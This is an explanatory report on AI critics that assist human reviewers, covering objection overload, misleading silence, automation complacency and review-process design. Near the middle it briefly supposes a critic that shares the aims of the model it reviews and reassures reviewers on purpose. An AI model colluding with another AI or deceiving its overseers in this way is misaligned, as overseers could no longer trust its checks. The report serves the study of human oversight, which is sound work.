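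In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking themselves when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five combinations are too few to separate the effect of the critic's limited ability from that of the reduced checking, and all the judges were AIs. Human reviewers may be just as tempted to count a critic's opinion as a check, but nobody has run this version of the experiment with people.

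## When do too many objections overwhelm reviewers?

Extra objections start to do harm once a critic raises more than the reviewer has time to check. Past that point, the critic can name more real faults while the reviewer catches fewer, because false objections take up time the reviewer needed for true ones. False objections also lead reviewers to start skipping objections, including true ones. But accuracy alone doesn't prevent overload. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, have found a flood of mostly correct AI reports harder to handle than an earlier flood of nonsense.

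### From two objections to ten

Suppose each output contains two real faults, and a reviewer has 20 minutes per output. Checking an objection takes five minutes, so the reviewer can check four. The developer gradually raises the number of objections per output from two to ten, listed in no particular order. OpenAI could similarly get fuller critiques from CriticGPT by accepting more false objections.

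| Objections per output | Recall | Precision | Objections checked | Faults caught in 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 70% | 35% | 4 | 140 |
| 6 | 80% | 27% | 4 | 107 |
| 8 | 85% | 21% | 4 | 85 |
| 10 | 90% | 18% | 4 | 72 |

Going from two objections to ten nearly doubles recall, yet the reviewer catches 28% fewer faults. The number caught is the number of objections checked times their precision. The reviewer has time to check only four objections, so higher recall helps up to that point. Beyond it, any fall in precision lowers the number caught. With about seven or more objections, the reviewer catches fewer faults than with two. The table also doesn't count any faults the reviewer finds unaided in the ten minutes left over after checking two objections.

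The figures in the table hold only if the reviewer keeps checking objections, and false objections discourage that. If a new user of the ten-objection critic checks four objections, all four will be false about 45% of the time, compared with 6% at the two-objection critic's precision. After spending 20 minutes on false objections, the reviewer may read less of the next critique. If they check two objections per output instead of four, they catch 36 faults in 100 outputs instead of 72.

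Skipping the critic's objections can be the right choice. At 18% precision, the reviewer spends about 28 minutes on checks for each fault found. A reviewer who finds a fault every 20 minutes by reading the output unaided would do better to ignore this critic. But the reviewer may keep ignoring it out of habit after the developer has improved it.

### False alarms and the 70% figure

Psychologists have studied the same problem with alarms and other diagnostic aids, which warn an operator that something may be wrong. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined results from 20 studies and estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one if its reliability was below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, which cites their review, puts the threshold at around 75%. It adds that people may keep relying on an aid below the threshold even when they would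 do better to ignore it.

Reliability here means the share of the aid's signals that are right, counting silence as a signal. The earlier critic that was right about 80% of outputs is therefore well above the threshold, even though most of its objections were false. A critic that never objects is useless, but it is 99% reliable if one output in 100 is flawed.

Later evidence doesn't support a single threshold for every task. The break-even points given earlier for AI help range from about 49% to 69%. The 70% figure is best read as an average of how people in the experiments behind it used their aids, often while busy with a second task.

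Alarm researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm and "reliance" to mean trusting that all is well when there is no alarm. When Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley tested 32 students in 2007, false alarms weakened reliance as well as compliance, while misses seemed to weaken only reliance. If reviewers react the same way, a critic that raises many false objections will lead them to pay less attention to its objections, and it will also save them less time when it raises none.

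A reviewer can read the reasons for a written objection and dismiss some objections at a glance, whereas an operator can judge a warning light only by how often it has been right before. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT warned that two new log messages might duplicate each other, although they were in alternative branches of the program and only one could ever appear. Reviewers can also learn to skip complaints about style and still read the ones about security.

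On the other hand, reading an objection takes longer than noticing a warning light. An operator often finds out soon whether an alarm was false, but a reviewer who skips an objection may never learn that it was correct. The general pattern in the alarm research probably carries over to AI critics, but the 70% threshold probably doesn't.

### Two floods of reports

The maintainers of curl have to decide which of the faults reported by AI tools are real. These tools aren't critics in the strict sense, because people wrote most of curl's code. From 2019, the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's reports were "AI slop" and only about 5% of all reports were genuine vulnerabilities.

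Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per genuine vulnerability. Some members of the security team had only about three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg first tried to change reporters' behavior. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he asked them to declare whether they had used AI, and they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked a little. The project ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

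The made-up reports then largely stopped. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg's April post, reports that 15% to 16% of submissions were now confirmed vulnerabilities and many more described real bugs. Nobody can tell how much of this improvement came from ending the rewards, because the models were improving over the same months. But submissions also came in at about twice the 2025 rate, and by October the project was receiving about ten reports a day in its busiest week.

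High-quality reports take more time to handle, according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), slides for an October talk that put the work at "hours to days per issue". A maintainer can reject a report about a function that doesn't exist as soon as they look for the function. But when a true report involves a strange combination of settings, they have to work out whether anyone would use those settings and what an attacker could do.

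A critic's precision can depend heavily on what it claims. In November, Anthropic reported 45 security vulnerabilities in curl's code after scanning it at the project's request. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. So 11% of the reports identified a real vulnerability, while 91% identified a real bug of some kind. Stenberg praised the reports' quality but thought they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, and wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

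### A long list that was easy to use

An earlier set of AI findings caused much less trouble. In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 possible faults, most of them found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) reports that the list led to about 50 fixes and that remarkably few of the findings were complete false positives. Rogers and Stanislav Fort of the company Aisle then sent more lists. *Daniel's week* of October 17 (Stenberg, 2025) reports that the maintainers went through 809 issues in all, and confirmed and fixed about 15% of them.

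Stenberg mostly credits the tools for this, though Rogers's judgment may also have helped. Rogers had 15 years' experience in cybersecurity, according to the Swedish electronics site etn.se, and may well have removed some nonsense before sending the lists. Even so, about 85% of the entries led to no fix.

The findings also took little time to judge. Many were small slips, such as a mixed-up variable or a memory leak, and came with the file and line number. Stenberg and a colleague did most of the work on the first list in a couple of days. If that means two working days each, they spent about ten minutes per entry, or 40 minutes per fix. A security report that year took at least nine times as long as an entry. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a claimed vulnerability needs more care than a claimed memory leak, but it suggests why reviewers can still welcome a long list with many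 rejected entries.

### Filtered comments at a conference

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, report a randomised trial at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. An AI read people's reviews of submitted papers and privately suggested improvements, mostly telling reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific. Its suggestions had to pass a filter, and reviewers could ignore them.

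Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote comments on each review, and a third merged them. A fourth checked the comments for accuracy and removed any that seemed superficial or nitpicky, because the researchers didn't want to overwhelm or annoy reviewers. A fifth formatted the rest, and four automatic tests then checked that the comments were constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the review, and had the right format. If any test failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. None of these tests checked whether a comment was true, so only the fourth copy's accuracy check protected reviewers from false ones.

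The AI commented on 18,946 reviews, with three or four comments on each on average. It didn't comment on 2,692 others because they needed no comments, and the tests blocked its comments on another 829. Of the reviewers who got comments, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% in the control group. They adopted about 12,000 of the roughly 70,000 comments, or just under 18%.

Two researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 revised reviews without knowing which was which, and they preferred the new version 89% of the time. These reviews came from people who had adopted more than 60% of the AI's comments, so the figure measures how good the changes were when reviewers took the advice seriously. The comments did not significantly change how many papers the conference accepted.

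Among reviewers who revised their reviews, those who had received fewer comments adopted a larger share of them. This could be because long lists discourage people, or because careless reviewers attract more comments from the AI and adopt fewer of them. The trial had no group that received unfiltered comments, so it can't show how much the filter helped.

Some reviewers may have rejected comments for reasons unrelated to how many they received. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) concluded from a survey and interviews that reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted comments that challenged their authority to evaluate the paper.

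### How often programmers act on AI comments

Studies of AI code-review tools report very different figures, partly because they measure different things. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often programmers changed the code as a comment suggested. For the four tools with enough data, they did so after 0.9% to 19.2% of comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of comments by people in the same projects. Tools that commented on a specific block of lines had higher rates than those that commented on a whole file.

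A year later, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher figures from 54,713 comments on public Python projects. Programmers resolved 72.9% of comments by GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% by Cursor and 54.8% by OpenAI's Codex. But "resolved" mostly means that someone closed the discussion thread, and *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that closing a thread is different from repairing the fault. A programmer who is tired of objections can close a thread without reading it, so an overloaded team could still have a high resolution rate.

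An unresolved comment isn't necessarily a bad one. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments got a reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions and found that in 114 the programmer had accepted the comment, in 112 the programmer defended a deliberate design choice, and in 67 the comment was wrong. Nobody knows whether programmers rejected the other 14,596 comments or never read them.

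Both studies found that programmers were more likely to act on short comments and on comments that included code. The AI comments in Cynthia and colleagues' data averaged about 790 characters, four times the average in an earlier collection of review comments. Long text is a burden even when all of it is true. Stenberg complains in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI reports on curl now run to hundreds of lines and are repetitive, and curl asks people in its reporting policy to explain the problem briefly in their own words.

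Many of an AI reviewer's comments could be removed without any loss. *Studying Quality Improvements* examined ChatGPT's comments that matched nothing a human reviewer had written. Of the 269 that the researchers evaluated, 43% were meaningful, 25% were not, and 32% were generic. Most of the generic comments asked the programmer to double-check the change or consider whether it needed other changes, and a programmer can't prove such a comment wrong.

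Developers can remove some incorrect objections before reviewers see them. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) reports that a critic reached 57.03% precision when trained on examples organised by a list of review rules, compared with 16.83% when trained on a random sample of the same size. A second model then filters the critic's comments, a step the paper calls essential for reliable use. The precision figures come from a test on stored code, so they don't show how many more faults programmers caught.

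### Ways to shorten the list

Ranking is the mildest remedy because it removes no objections. If the ten-objection critic put its most credible objections first, the reviewer would catch about 140 faults in 100 outputs instead of 72, because the first four objections would be the same as in the shorter list. The reviewer would still miss any fault that the critic ranks too low. A critic that ranks by confidence alone may also put spelling mistakes at the top, so the ranking should also account for how much harm each fault would do.

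Capping the number of objections does little without a good ranking. Four objections picked at random from the ten would still give the reviewer only 72 faults. With a good ranking, a cap saves reading time and may keep reviewers from giving up, but it omits the most from the worst outputs, because a program with eight serious faults gets the same four objections as a program with two. The curl project lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at a time, which may delay a good change but doesn't discard it.

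Some developers keep only the objections on which several critics agree. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) combines this rule with a score for nitpicks and a limit on the number of comments. The agreement rule discards any fault that only one critic notices, although finding such faults is a main reason to use several critics. It also lets some false objections through, because critics repeat their mistakes. Farrag asked models to review programs again after they had rejected code labelled correct, and only 28 of 167 rejections became acceptances. Some of the other 139 rejections were probably right, since many of those programs turned out to have real defects.

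A severity threshold depends on accurate severity ratings, and whoever reports a fault has a reason to exaggerate. Since late October 2026, the curl project has handled only high and critical vulnerabilities in private and asked people to report the rest in public, where more volunteers can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, estimates that over 90% of recent submissions fell below the threshold. However, public reporting lets attackers read about the lesser vulnerabilities before users have a repaired version. The project considered dismissing the lowest severity category altogether, but another body could still list those vulnerabilities officially, and the project would then have to deal with them.

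The most effective filter for code is probably to require a test that fails because of the alleged fault. A person, or preferably a machine, has to run the test, because reports can include made-up evidence. One fake report in Stenberg's slides described an invented debugging session for a crash that never happened. A genuine test shows that the program misbehaves, but not that the misbehaviour matters. Anthropic's 45 reports came with tests, and the maintainers still had to decide that 36 described ordinary bugs.

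Requiring proof also removes true objections that are hard to prove. At ICLR, the AI could tell a reviewer that they had misunderstood a paper only if it was certain and could quote the passage that showed the mistake. Thakkar and colleagues found that it therefore rarely commented on misunderstandings, even though a misread paper is a more serious problem than a vague sentence in a review.

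## When does a critic's silence or approval mislead reviewers?

A critic's silence or approval is most misleading on hard outputs, where the critic is likely to miss a fault and the reviewer is unlikely to notice it. Most of the remedies for overload make a critic flag fewer problems, so reviewers must interpret its silence more often. Reviewers can be misled even when they check the output themselves. In one experiment, people spent about 20 minutes researching each of an AI's answers and became more confident even in the wrong ones.

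### What silence is worth

A critic's silence is evidence that an output is sound only if the critic would probably have objected to a flawed one. In the earlier example, the critic objected to 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones, so its silence cut the chance of a fault from 10% to 2.7%. But that 80% is an average over easy and hard outputs.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 outputs are hard. The critic catches 20% of the faults in the hard outputs and 95% of the faults in the rest. It also objects to 20% of the sound outputs in each group.

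| | Easy outputs | Hard outputs | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Flawed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Flawed, and the critic objects | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| No objection | 580 | 160 | 740 |
| Flawed, and no objection | 4 (0.7%) | 16 (10%) | 20 (2.7%) |

The totals are the same as before, but the critic's silence about a hard output is now uninformative. The critic objects to 20% of flawed hard outputs and 20% of sound ones, so the chance of a fault is 10% both before and after it stays silent. A reviewer who assumes 2.7% underestimates the risk by a factor of almost four.

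The true risk could easily be higher, because outputs that are hard to check are often hard to produce. If the model had got 60 of the 200 hard outputs wrong instead of 20, the chance of a fault when the critic is silent would be 30%. The critic may also be similar to the model it is checking, and Shi and colleagues found that language models' errors tend to overlap.

The reviewer may struggle with the same outputs as the critic. Suppose that of 100 flawed outputs, 80 are easy to catch and 20 are hard, and the critic misses 4 of the easy ones and 16 of the hard ones. A reviewer working alone catches 60 of the 100. If the reviewer's misses were unrelated to the critic's, only 8 flawed outputs would get past both. But if the reviewer catches 70% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, which still makes 60, then 14 get past both, and about 13 of them are hard.

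Reviewers can sometimes recognise which cases are hard for a critic. For example, the critics that Yang and colleagues tested did worse on large code changes, so a critic's silence about a large change deserves less weight than its silence about a small one.

### Approving an answer on its own terms

Some critics explicitly approve an output. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic had to agree or disagree with another model's solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of right and wrong approvals.

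| Critic and task | Share of all solutions that were wrong | Share of approved solutions that were wrong | Share of wrong solutions that the critic approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 38% | 12% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 40% | 26% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B, programs | 32% | 21% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, programs | 26% | 9% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 35% | 19% | 37% |

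Approval was useful evidence in every case, but two critics approved more than half of the wrong solutions. All five critics approved wrong solutions more often than they objected to right ones. The instructions may have encouraged approval, since in at least one programming experiment they told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution.

To find out why the critics went wrong, the researchers had Claude Opus label the reasoning in a set of transcripts. In 85% to 100% of the wrong approvals it labelled, the critic had adopted the first model's rule, or its account of what the program should do, and checked the solution against that instead of the original problem. These shares are uncertain because no person checked the labels.

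A critic could make the same mistake with the `/safedir` program by accepting the program's rule that any path starting with "/safedir" is safe. The critic could then confirm that the program always enforces this rule and approve the program, even though the rule is wrong.

The paper's clearest examples involve AI judges working without a critic. In one, a model had to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The model described its answer as four copies of the new grid, two of them flipped. The judge approved the answer after checking that it matched this description, but 165 of its cells were wrong. The description contradicted one of the puzzle's examples, but the judge never compared the two.

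In another case, a judge approved a faulty program after working through the examples in the problem statement and one trivial input, and presented the results in a table of ticks. Critics can make the same mistake, but here a critic helped correct it. When the critic challenged an assumption behind the program, the judge devised a new test and rejected the program.

However, some judges checked less for themselves when they had a critic. All the judges were AI models, so these experiments don't show how often people accept an answer's framing in this way.

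### Twenty minutes of research per question

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could find an AI's mistakes if they had more time, web access and a checklist. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered much the same topics as in the first study.

For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and estimated again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and estimated once more. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

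Half the participants also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. One task was to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and the list sensibly suggested looking up both. It also suggested checking the Lojban for "at the funeral, I" and "can only", but these phrases were identical in the two translations. Confirming them might make GPT-4 look competent but could not show which translation was better.

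The lists did not help participants, who were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by copying GPT-4. A separate group of ten people who saw nothing from GPT-4 also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but there is no sign that GPT-4's answers helped people do better than they could on their own.

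Doing research made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although their confidence in right answers rose more. The lists made people gain less confidence in right answers but did not make them more sceptical of wrong ones.

Paying a bonus for correct answers did not solve the problem either. Among the first 67 participants, those with lists did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%). The researchers then offered the remaining 39 participants $15 per correct answer and changed the instructions somewhat. The gap disappeared, but these participants grew more confident in wrong answers.

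The quality of the lists was probably part of the problem. Experts thought only about 40% of the checking questions were likely to guide a non-expert's research usefully. But for each of GPT-4's wrong answers, they found at least one useful question that participants could have followed up.

### Confidence without correction

Researching a wrong answer can make people more confident in it, because most of its claims may be true. Suppose GPT-4 supports each answer with five claims. If the answer is right, all five are true, and if it is wrong, one is false. A person who checks three claims at random will miss the false one in 40% of wrong answers, and will have found three true claims that seem to support the answer.

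A person who has confirmed three claims can reasonably be more confident in the answer. If GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, the chance that this answer is right rises to 88%. But in 60% of wrong answers, the person finds the false claim and rejects the answer, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 35%.

In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Participants must have found the errors too rarely and given too much weight to whatever they did confirm. Recchia and colleagues suggest this was confirmation bias, in which people who expected GPT-4 to be right became more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims, even one that did not settle the question. Alternatively, a short web search may mislead non-experts on the same questions that GPT-4 got wrong. The group that saw no AI answers was too small for the experiment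 to separate these explanations.

GPT-4 was giving answers in this study, not reviewing them, but a critic's approval could have a similar effect if it lists what the critic checked. Suppose a critic reports that the `/safedir` program converts relative paths correctly and refuses a request for `/safedir/../etc/passwd`. Both statements are true, and a reviewer can confirm them in a minute or two. The reviewer may then feel they have checked the program thoroughly, although neither test involves a folder with a name similar to `/safedir`.

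### Do people stop trusting an assistant that is always wrong?

A critic would be less likely to falsely reassure reviewers if they learned from experience how reliable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people do learn this about an AI adviser, but only if someone tells them the correct answers.

Students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The table shows how many students changed their minds in that conversation.

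| Fifth question | Correct answer shown after each conversation? | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The other two come from an experiment that randomly assigned students to see the correct answers or not, so they are better evidence of the effect of feedback. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

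The students did resist some of the chatbot's wrong arguments. In the first four conversations of the randomised experiment, students who got no feedback and disagreed with the chatbot switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But this did not make them warier of the chatbot in the fifth conversation.

In a further experiment that included feedback, people trusted AI advisers more than human ones from the start. A good record did not significantly raise their trust above its initial level in the planned comparison, but a mixed record lowered their trust in the AI. Reviewers may therefore trust a new critic from the start, and lose that trust only if they learn of its mistakes.

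Unlike most critics, the chatbots were told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to make things up. Students were less likely to change their minds after a one-line hint with no argument (17%) than after a conversation (42%). Silence or a brief approval is more like the hint, so it probably persuades fewer people than a conversation would. Without feedback, though, a hint's track record made no difference either.

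Reviewers who check a false objection find out within minutes that it was false, but they discover a fault the critic missed only when it causes trouble, and perhaps not even then. Their opinion of the critic will therefore depend mainly on its objections. A critic that objects rarely and is usually right when it does will seem reliable even if it misses nine faults in ten.

Even people who realise that an assistant is unreliable may not know why. Students who saw the correct answers thought the always-wrong chatbot was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. A critic rewarded for persuading people, or one that shares the aims of the model it reviews, could reassure reviewers on purpose.

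### Looking without noticing

Automation complacency is the tendency to pay less attention to a task because a machine also seems to be doing it. It can affect people who still appear to be doing the whole job. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects such as scratches and cracks. Some students worked alone. The others double-checked the work of a robot that had supposedly already marked the defects on the images.

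The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the images. In the last quarter, it missed five defects. Students who checked the robot's work found an average of 3.3 of these five, while students who worked alone found 4.2.

The images were blurred except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each image the students examined. Both groups examined around 90% of each image, took about the same time, and said they had put in a lot of effort. Cymek and colleagues think the students who inspected images after the robot looked at the missed defects without properly taking them in. If so, a manager who monitored only the time people spend on reviews would not notice the problem.

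The evidence is fairly weak because it rests on five defects and a p-value of 0.029 that appears to come from a one-sided test. The robot also seems to have done harm only where it failed, and it helped a lot overall. If students kept its correct marks, they and the robot together found about 98% of the defects, compared with about 80% for students working alone.

A better critic could make reviewers less attentive. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of people who check each other's work, notes that people are more likely to slack off when their partner performs well. Earlier experiments did not find this effect with a moderately reliable partner, and people sometimes work harder to make up for a poor one. If reviewers treat critics the same way, they will overlook more of the faults that a critic with higher recall still misses,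 which will offset some of its benefit.

### When a recorded check replaces human review

An organisation may deliberately reduce human review because it has a record that an AI checked everything. Suppose a company's reviewers read all 1,000 outputs and catch 60 of the 100 flawed ones. The company then adds an AI critic and has them review only the outputs the critic objects to, which cuts their workload by about three quarters.

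If the critic objects to 80 of 100 flawed outputs, and reviewers judge its objections correctly 90% of the time, 28 flawed outputs get through instead of 40. The company saves time and makes fewer mistakes. If all the outputs are hard and the critic objects to only 20 of the 100 flawed ones, 82 get through. In both cases, the company can truthfully report that an AI checked every output and a person reviewed every objection.

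In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that these policies create a false sense of security. Research suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them and that training does not eliminate automation bias. Requiring human oversight can therefore make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

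Green writes about people who oversee algorithms directly, and relies on other researchers' experiments rather than a test of the policies themselves. Still, an AI critic could make the problem worse. The reviewer may relax because the critic has already checked the output, and the manager may relax because a reviewer has approved it. Each may assume that the other check would have caught a serious fault, even if both checks tend to miss the same faults.

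Green thinks an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than simply add more human oversight. The public should then be able to review that case, and the agency should need democratic approval before it adopts the algorithm. By this standard, a log of AI checks and human signatures is not enough, because it shows only that people followed the procedure, not how many faults the procedure missed.

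## How can a review process use an unreliable critic and test whether it helps?

Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they read a critique is a sensible first step, but experiments suggest that it only reduces over-reliance. Other choices, such as which outputs get a critic and who settles disagreements, depend heavily on the task, so a team has to test its own process. The test must measure how often reviewers correct the critic's mistakes, because average accuracy can rise even as reviewers get worse at correcting them.

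### What the reviewer has to decide

People who are unsure what overseeing an AI involves tend to redo its work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people with grading experience 82 test answers that an OpenAI model had already graded. They had 20 minutes to check the grades, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most still started grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They later said that this was inefficient and that their goal was unachievable. One participant knew the job was to oversee the AI, but the layout of the answers brought back "old habits" from grading exams.

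The participants then redesigned the screens on paper. Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade, and one group separated finding errors from fixing them. These changes could save time, but without a decision on each grade, nobody can tell whether a person approved it or never looked at it. The researchers didn't test the designs or report how many grading errors participants caught, so the workshops provide more evidence that the problem exists than that these designs would solve it.

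A reviewer with an AI critic could be asked to decide either whether each objection is true or whether the output is good enough to use. The first job is quick, but nobody looks for faults the critic missed. For the second, the reviewer needs time to read both the output and the critique.

Reviewers also need to know which mistakes matter most. One workshop participant looked for points the AI had wrongly awarded and felt bad about taking them away from students. Another looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more. Without instructions, two reviewers of the same outputs may try to prevent opposite mistakes.

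### Judging before reading the critique

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before they follow an AI. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

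These three obstacles reduced over-reliance, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so the obstacles may be least useful to reviewers who tend to hurry.

More recent experiments with language models also show that forming a judgment before seeing the advice isn't enough. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers arranged for the advice on the logic questions to be right half the time. Accuracy on these questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1%, but it would have reached 62.1% if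 people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

Some participants got plain advice, while others got advice with an added safeguard. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice contradicted a person's first answer.

| Safeguard | Followed the advice when it was right | Did not follow it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify the advice | 71% | 56% |
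| Highlighting of words the model was unsure of | 52% | 62% |
| Argument that left out the answer | 58% | 63% |

People given plain advice switched to a wrong suggestion 56% of the time, even after committing to their own answer. Leaving out the suggested answer significantly reduced this, as did highlighting, but people also seemed to follow good advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. If the figures are taken at face value, highlighting helps people choose the right source only if the advice is wrong in more than 44% of disagreements.

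The reminder seemed to help in both columns. However, in the bean task it didn't significantly improve people's choices between their own estimates and the AI's, and similar warnings didn't prevent over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. A reminder takes almost no effort to add, but a team shouldn't count on it to work.

An AI that comments on a person's own reasoning is closer to a critic than one that recommends an answer. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had 21 people adjust a portfolio of investment funds on a simulated trading platform. With one AI assistant, participants wrote down their planned changes and reasons, and the assistant inserted comments into their text. The other assistant recommended funds. The comments led to slightly better results and fitted better into people's thinking, while the recommendations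 took less effort and gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred. The sample is very small and there is no single correct portfolio, so this is only weak evidence that the comments improve decisions.

A code reviewer could use the same method. Someone checking the `/safedir` program might write that it is safe because it opens only files whose path starts with "/safedir". The critic could then reply that the path of a file in `/safedir-old` also starts that way. This objection addresses the reviewer's mistake directly. In a general critique, the reviewer might overlook it among points they have already considered.

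Judging before reading the critique takes time, and it may make reviewers defend their first answer against a correct objection. In *Beyond AI advice*, even correct advice usually failed to change people's minds when it contradicted their own view. To limit these drawbacks, a team can keep the first record short, with a verdict, a confidence rating and the most worrying fault. The team can later use this record to see which decisions changed after the reviewer read the critique.

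### Which outputs get a critic

A critic probably helps most where reviewers are already fairly good at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone in cases where people were the better of the two, but they did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

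Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments with the same design in which an AI was right 73% of the time, one on spotting fake hotel reviews and the other on classifying pictures of birds. People alone judged 55% of the hotel reviews correctly, and with the AI's help they reached 69%, still below the AI alone. They classified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Unfortunately, teams most want help with outputs that their reviewers find hard.

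Another option is to give the critic and the reviewer different parts of the work. In code review, the critic could search for inputs that make a program fail, while the reviewer decides whether the program does what the customer wanted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated an earlier analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found better results where people and AI divided a task. This finding is only a correlation, and some of the data may be wrong because AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, with limited human checking.

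Participants in the grading workshops suggested that people should check borderline grades and grades the AI was unsure about. This saves time only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which it wasn't on Xu and colleagues' questions about deception.

Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the outputs that no rule picks out. In the earlier example, the critic raised no objection to 740 outputs, of which 20 were flawed. If reviewers check 74 of these at ten minutes each, they spend about 12 hours and find two flawed outputs on average. They have a 12% chance of finding none, so one sample without flaws is weak evidence that the critic misses few. A team can learn more for the same effort by sampling hard outputs more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the overall miss rate.

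### Who settles disagreements

If the critic and the reviewer disagree about something a test can settle, someone should run the test. Other disagreements can go to a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice, as in *Beyond AI advice*. That procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice but often needed the second person, so a team that can't provide one every time could refer only the disagreements about serious faults.

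The second reviewer needs to stay independent but still see useful evidence from the critic. If the critic finds two contradictory clauses in a contract, a second reviewer who isn't told may miss the contradiction. A reasonable compromise is for the second reviewer to judge the output alone and then read the critic's objection, without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

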